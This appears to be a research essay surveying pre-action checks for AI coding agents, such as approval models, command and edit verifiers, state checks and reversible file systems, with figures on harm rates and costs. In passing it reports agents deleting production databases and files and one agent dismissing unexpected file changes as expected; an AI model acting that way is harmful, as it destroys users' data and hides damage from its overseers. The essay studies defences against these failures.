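Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked the agent to run also deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. In Claude Code, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with the built-in auto mode and in 6.9% with Caper. Both used the same agent and the same approving model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so these figures do not describe auto mode as Anthropic deploys it.

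Another comparison used Caper outside Claude Code. It changed only what the approving model received, so it separates the effect of more information from that of more caution.

| Information for the approving model | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

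When the model couldn't see the effects, it prevented much of the harm by blocking most of the harmless commands too. Predicting the effects led to the least harm, but it beat observing them by only four tasks in 102, which could be chance. Prediction also raised more false alarms than observation, and that difference is much larger. If one task in 1,000 were dangerous and each needless block cost $2, prediction would be better only if failing to block a dangerous task cost more than about $31,000.

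The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report. The isolated copy added roughly half a second to each allowed command. On a broader set of 682 tasks, where the harm was not always hidden inside a tool, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced harm less, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

Caper can undo only what happens inside its copy. The PocketOS agent deleted the database by sending a command to Railway over the internet. Caper blocks network access during the trial, so its report would have shown an attempted connection but not what Railway would have deleted. Caper might have exposed the Windows junction deletion if the copy included the live project and the links into it.

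### Work that users still approve by hand

Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than under the old default, according to Vorwerck. Some of the customers Vorwerck describes still don't rely on auto mode for their most sensitive work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, checks each tool call himself when a session can change production systems, because he weighs the time saved against how bad a mistake could be. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, uses auto mode in every session but has configured it not to approve emails and messages to other people.

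These choices make another of Anthropic's comparisons harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

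If people switch to manual approval when they work on production systems, those sessions will contain more serious accidents even if the checks are just as good. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is in ordinary use. The tester study is better evidence for comparing people with the classifier, because both judged the same commands.

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production, and users can set rules that force a prompt for particular commands in auto mode. If 0.8% of the actions in a 500-action session were irreversible, asking only about those would produce four prompts. After 50 prompts, testers stopped only 5% of dangerous commands. They stopped only 17% even when they had seen few prompts, so each of the four would also need to show what the command will affect, such as the name of the database, its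 owner and when somebody last used it.

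## Automatic checks that run in milliseconds

Reviewing a command with a language model, as Claude Code's classifier does, takes time, and asking a person takes longer. Ordinary software can catch some mistakes much faster, because they involve simple facts such as whether a program is installed. *Look Before You Leap: Pre-Action Verification for LLM Agents* (Althoubi, 2026) measures how much such software can catch. (It is unrelated to Ye and colleagues' study of agents that survey their environment, which has the same main title.) Althoubi's verifier, a program that uses no language model, inspects each command or file edit just before it takes effect and either allows or refuses it.

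### Why silent failures matter

Althoubi sorts attempted actions by outcome:

- In a success, the action has the intended effect.
- In a clean failure, the action has no effect and the agent learns this, so it can try again.
- In a silent failure, the action takes effect but does the wrong thing, and no error appears.

Silent failures are hard to count in ordinary use because people discover them only when something else breaks, if at all. Althoubi solves this by deciding what the correct file should contain before running each edit. Althoubi then writes instructions for producing that file, slightly changes the starting file, and applies the instructions. If the result differs from the correct file and no error has appeared, the edit has failed silently.

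Agents rely heavily on error messages. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models and planted faults in their tools. The agents treated the result as a problem 91% of the time when a tool returned an error, but 59% of the time when it returned a plausible but wrong value. Some of that 59% was probably luck, since they also reported a problem in 27% of cases where nothing was wrong. Asking two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference.

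An agent that trusts any reply without an error message would probably miss both the false information that Kraishan planted in the tools' replies and a misplaced edit, which damages the file itself. A verifier that turns a silent failure into an error therefore gives the agent a much better chance of noticing it.

### Three checks on a shell command

For shell commands, the verifier checks that the command follows the shell's grammar, that the program is installed, and that the program accepts the options in the command, such as `-r` or `--force`. It checks the options against a list it extracts from the program's help text and manual. If it can't extract a list, it abstains, letting the command through without a verdict.

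Althoubi tested this on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. One fifth of the commands were valid examples that people had written. The rest were invalid, split equally among four kinds of error: missing programs, bad grammar, invented long options and invented short options.

| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program exists, grammar | 50.0% | 0% |
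| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The median check took 2.55 milliseconds. The verifier can take a few seconds to read a program's help text for the first time, but it then keeps the list it got from that text.

The first two checks catch half the errors because two of the four groups contain exactly the errors they detect. Their perfect scores on those groups were guaranteed, since Althoubi used the same tools to confirm that the commands were invalid. These two checks would help less with an agent that often invents options but rarely invents programs.

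All the false alarms came from real options that were missing from the extracted lists. The most ambiguous have a single dash and several letters, such as `-name`, which could be one option or several combined. Skipping these removed three in ten false alarms. It missed no additional errors, but only because none of the planted errors had this form. The test is weak evidence about the errors agents actually make, because its only real agent commands, 42 from a Claude model, were all valid.

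False alarms would also be a larger share of the warnings in ordinary use, where most commands are valid. If 2% of an agent's commands were invalid, then in 1,000 commands the verifier would catch 19 of the 20 invalid ones and flag about 69 valid ones, so nearly four in five warnings would be wrong. Althoubi therefore recommends blocking a command only if it fails the grammar or program check, and warning the agent about a suspicious option. Even the program check can be wrong about user-defined shortcuts, so the verifier should abstain on those.

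An unsupported option usually makes a program stop with an error, so this verifier mostly saves the agent a wasted step. It could prevent real damage when one line contains several commands, if it checks the whole line before any of it runs. For example, an agent might write a line that backs up a folder and then deletes the folder. If the backup program rejects an option, the shell may delete the folder anyway.

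### Edits by line number and by quoted text

When a coding agent edits a file, it describes the change and a separate program applies it. The file may have changed since the agent read it, perhaps because the agent itself edited it.

Suppose an agent is raising the number of retries in a clean-up script's settings from 3 to 5. It finds the setting on line 12 and sends an instruction to replace line 12 with `retries = 5`. In the meantime, someone has added a line at the top of the file.

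| Line | When the agent read the file | When the edit arrives | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | `dry_run = True` | `keep_days = 30` | `keep_days = 30` |
| 12 | `retries = 3` | `dry_run = True` | `retries = 5` |
| 13 | `log = "clean.txt"` | `retries = 3` | `retries = 3` |

The edit erased the dry-run setting and left the old number of retries below the new one. If the script deletes files for real when that setting is missing, it will do so the next time it runs. No error appears, because the file did have a line 12 to replace.

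Now suppose the agent quotes the two lines it read, `dry_run = True` and `retries = 3`, and supplies their replacement. The program searches for the quoted text, finds it on lines 12 and 13, and makes the right change. If someone had already changed `retries` to 4, the program would find no match and reject the edit, and the agent would know to read the file again.

Althoubi compared these methods using 640 edits to 224 Python files. The disturbances moved lines up or down or changed their indentation. Each edit succeeded, failed silently, or failed cleanly.

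| How the edit finds its place in a disturbed file | Correct | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Closest match to the quoted text | 97.7% | 2.3% |

Naming the function to replace was also risky. Even in undisturbed files, 12.7% of these edits changed the wrong function because two functions had the same name. Quoted text can cause the same problem if it appears twice. When the program used the first match instead of refusing the edit, about 2% of edits by quoted text failed silently.

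Choosing the closest match completed 98% of single edits to disturbed files, but it failed silently 39% of the time when one edit had to change several places. Althoubi's safer alternative, Robust-Apply, requires a minimum amount of quoted text and makes the edit if that text matches in exactly one place. Otherwise, it accepts an approximate match only if its similarity is at least 0.90 (out of 1) and at least 0.20 higher than that of the next-best match. Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials but completed only 51% of single edits to disturbed files.

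Refusing this often is worthwhile if trying again is cheap. In 100 single edits to disturbed files, the closest-match method makes about 2.3 silent errors, while Robust-Apply refuses about 49 edits. If rereading the file and resending an edit costs five cents, the refusals cost about $2.45, so Robust-Apply is better whenever a silent error would cost more than about $1.07. This threshold doesn't depend on how often files change, because the two methods perform differently only on files that have changed.

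The agent has just read the lines it wants to change, so quoting them in the edit adds only a few words to its output. The program compares the quoted text with the file as it makes the edit. This works better than rereading a line before sending a line-number edit, because the file could change again after the agent looks.

Deletion commands could work the same way. A command that identifies its target only by an ID, like the one that deleted PocketOS's database, gives software nothing to compare with what the agent believes about the target. Suppose the agent also had to include the volume's name and environment in the command, and the hosting company rejected any mismatch. An agent that mistook a production volume for a staging one would write "staging" and get an error. The check would be less effective if the agent looked up the label and copied it without thinking, because the label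 would always match.

### Testing a call against the current state

A command can also be well formed but unsuited to the agent's project. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studied tool calls that rely on something that isn't there, such as a missing file or function. In 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, about 8% of calls (9,595 of 120,801) had this problem. An agent that recovered from one typically needed three more steps and 22,400 tokens, the small units of text that models process.

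StateMirror, which appeared in October 2026, tests a call's assumptions before the call runs. It first works out what the call needs. For example, `python reproduce.py` needs a file with that name in the current folder and any modules and functions the script imports. StateMirror then looks for each of these without changing anything. It reports a problem only when it has confirmed that something is missing, and lets the call through if it can't tell.

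In one example, an agent tried to search lines 100 to 1,200 of a file but put "100" where the search tool expected a filename. StateMirror found no file named "100".

Shan and colleagues had experts label 2,508 calls. StateMirror caught 72% of the bad ones, and 94% of its warnings were correct. The median check took 1.5 milliseconds, though one in 20 took more than 0.3 seconds. StateMirror's accuracy depended on testing each call's assumptions against the project. A version that extracted the same assumptions but flagged them all untested also flagged 90% of the sound calls.

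Language models did worse at the same job. The best of three caught 54% of the bad calls and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. It took a median of 18 seconds and used about 1,900 tokens per call. In the SWE-agent runs, each recovery averaged about 35,000 tokens. If 8% of calls are bad and each one caught saves that much, the model would save about 1,500 tokens per call checked, fewer than the 1,900 it uses. StateMirror uses no tokens, so it can check every call even when few are bad.

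Checking more deeply did not help. When Shan and colleagues followed a project's imports two levels further, they caught eight more bad calls but raised 11 more false alarms, and the slower checks took nearly three times as long.

These checks mainly save time and tokens. In 79 tasks where StateMirror had detected a bad call, blocking it and explaining the problem cut the average time from 739 to 623 seconds and token use by 12%. The agent solved 48 of the tasks with or without this help. In a separate live test, StateMirror issued 50 warnings but let the calls run, and 46 of the calls failed immediately. The warnings were accurate, but the agent would usually have learned of the problem from the error message a moment later.

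### Valid commands with the wrong target

A command to delete the wrong directory can pass every check described so far, because its grammar is correct and the program, options and directory all exist. Althoubi's verifier determines whether a command can run as written. It has no information about what the user wants or how important the directory is, so it treats a scratch folder and the only copy of a customer database the same way. In the formula for when to check, s is zero for this kind of mistake, so the check has no value here, even though it takes only 2.55 milliseconds. It could do harm if someone took a pass as evidence that the target was right.

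Developers can make some of these mistakes detectable if they anticipate the danger and add a test for it, which Shan and colleagues designed StateMirror to allow. For example, a test for links inside a folder before a recursive deletion could have stopped the Windows script that deleted 48,000 files.

An agent can try to think of the dangers itself, though this takes far more computing. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) introduces BlackSwan, which holds back any action that would change something. The agent states what the action should achieve and lists specific ways it could be wrong. It then looks for evidence of each problem, using queries that change nothing. If it finds any, it drafts a different action.

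In one example, a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent can confirm the total and the guest list from the invitation and still charge someone who cancelled. If it asks how the list could be wrong, it has a reason to look for a message saying someone cancelled.

With BlackSwan, an agent completed 85% of the harder tasks in AppWorld, compared with 58% without checks. ACCORD, an earlier method that looks for evidence supporting each action, reached 64% in the same tests and 70% in its creators' own tests. Listing the possible problems before investigating them was important. With the model's extended reasoning switched off, the agent completed 82% of tasks when it wrote the list first and 73% when it thought of possible problems while checking.

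BlackSwan rejected 54% of the actions it reviewed, compared with 8% for ACCORD. We can't treat the 54% as a false-alarm rate, because many of those actions may have been wrong. On three of the four models tested, agents with BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks but used 1.5 to 9.4 times as much computing. BlackSwan also can't resolve an ambiguous request, and may keep flagging the same uncertainty until somebody asks the user.

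Suppose such a review costs ten cents and catches half of all wrong targets. If one target in 10,000 is wrong, the review is worthwhile only when more than $2,000 is at stake. An agent should therefore use it for only a small share of its actions.

### Slower checks on selected steps

*SWE-VERIFIER* (October 2026) uses a small model to score each action a coding agent proposes. An action with a high score runs immediately. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives, and the small model scores them and chooses the best.

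The main test used 500 programming problems, with the model MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent.

| When the system compares alternatives | Problems solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| On 3.4% of steps, chosen by the small model | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| On every step, using an untrained small model | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| On every step, using the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 |

If an attempt without checks costs $1, selective checking costs about $5 per extra problem solved, while having the untrained small model compare alternatives at every step costs about $135. These figures exclude the cost of running the small model, although it has to score every action.

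The improvement is small enough that chance may explain part of it. One version of the system compared alternatives on only 0.45% of steps, about once every five problems, and still solved 76.9% of the problems. But the success rate also rose with a second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 72.6% to 74.3%, which makes it less likely that chance explains the whole effect.

The small model learned to recognize actions that help solve a programming problem, but its training didn't cover how much damage an action could do. It might give a high score to deleting a database if that seemed a sensible next step. To prevent accidents, a developer could instead trigger the slower check by type of action, as Claude Code does.

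### Checks that change what they inspect

A check can do damage. A test may write to the database it is testing, and a program that validates a settings file may also change the file. Lemos lost a production database because of tests, and the developer who lost 700 gigabytes of files lost them during the clean-up after a safety test.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes 11 tasks in which a routine command also does hidden damage, such as deleting source code. None of the four agents tested, including Claude Code and Codex, could reliably prevent the damage. The paper proposes YoloFS, a file system that holds changes back until the user accepts them. In one task with YoloFS, the agent noticed that two settings files had changed, read both, and decided that the changes "appear to be expected validation fixes", but the user could still reject them.

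*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* includes detailed instructions for preventing checks from damaging the work they test. A stronger model checked and repaired weaker models' work to produce examples for training them. It had to run any destructive check on a copy, or with temporary files and databases, and set a time limit on commands that might hang. After any check that could have changed something, it had to inspect the finished work again. A passing result didn't count if the check had left the work in the wrong state.

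Training on these examples raised the weaker models' success rates by 10 to 17 percentage points. The study doesn't show how much of this gain came from safer checks, or how often checks caused damage. After training, fewer than 2% of runs in these tasks turned a correct solution into a wrong one for any reason.

The formula can include this risk by counting the expected damage from the check as part of its cost. In the first section's example, a check on the $200,000 database prevented $18 of expected harm. If the check were a test with a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the database, it would add $20 of expected harm, and the agent would do better to skip it. Running the test on a copy would remove most of that risk.

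*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends the stricter rule that verifiers should only read. An agent can then repeat a check without causing further changes. But even reading can leave traces. If an agent connects to an old database to find out whether anyone still uses it, the system may record the connection as recent use, and the next agent to check could conclude that the database is still needed. It would be better to read the access log first.

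Even Althoubi's check for valid options carries a small risk of this kind. To list a program's options, the verifier may run the program with `--help` or `-h`, but `-h` doesn't always mean help. On many Linux systems, an administrator who runs `shutdown -h` schedules the machine to power off. Reading the manual page gives the same list without running the program.
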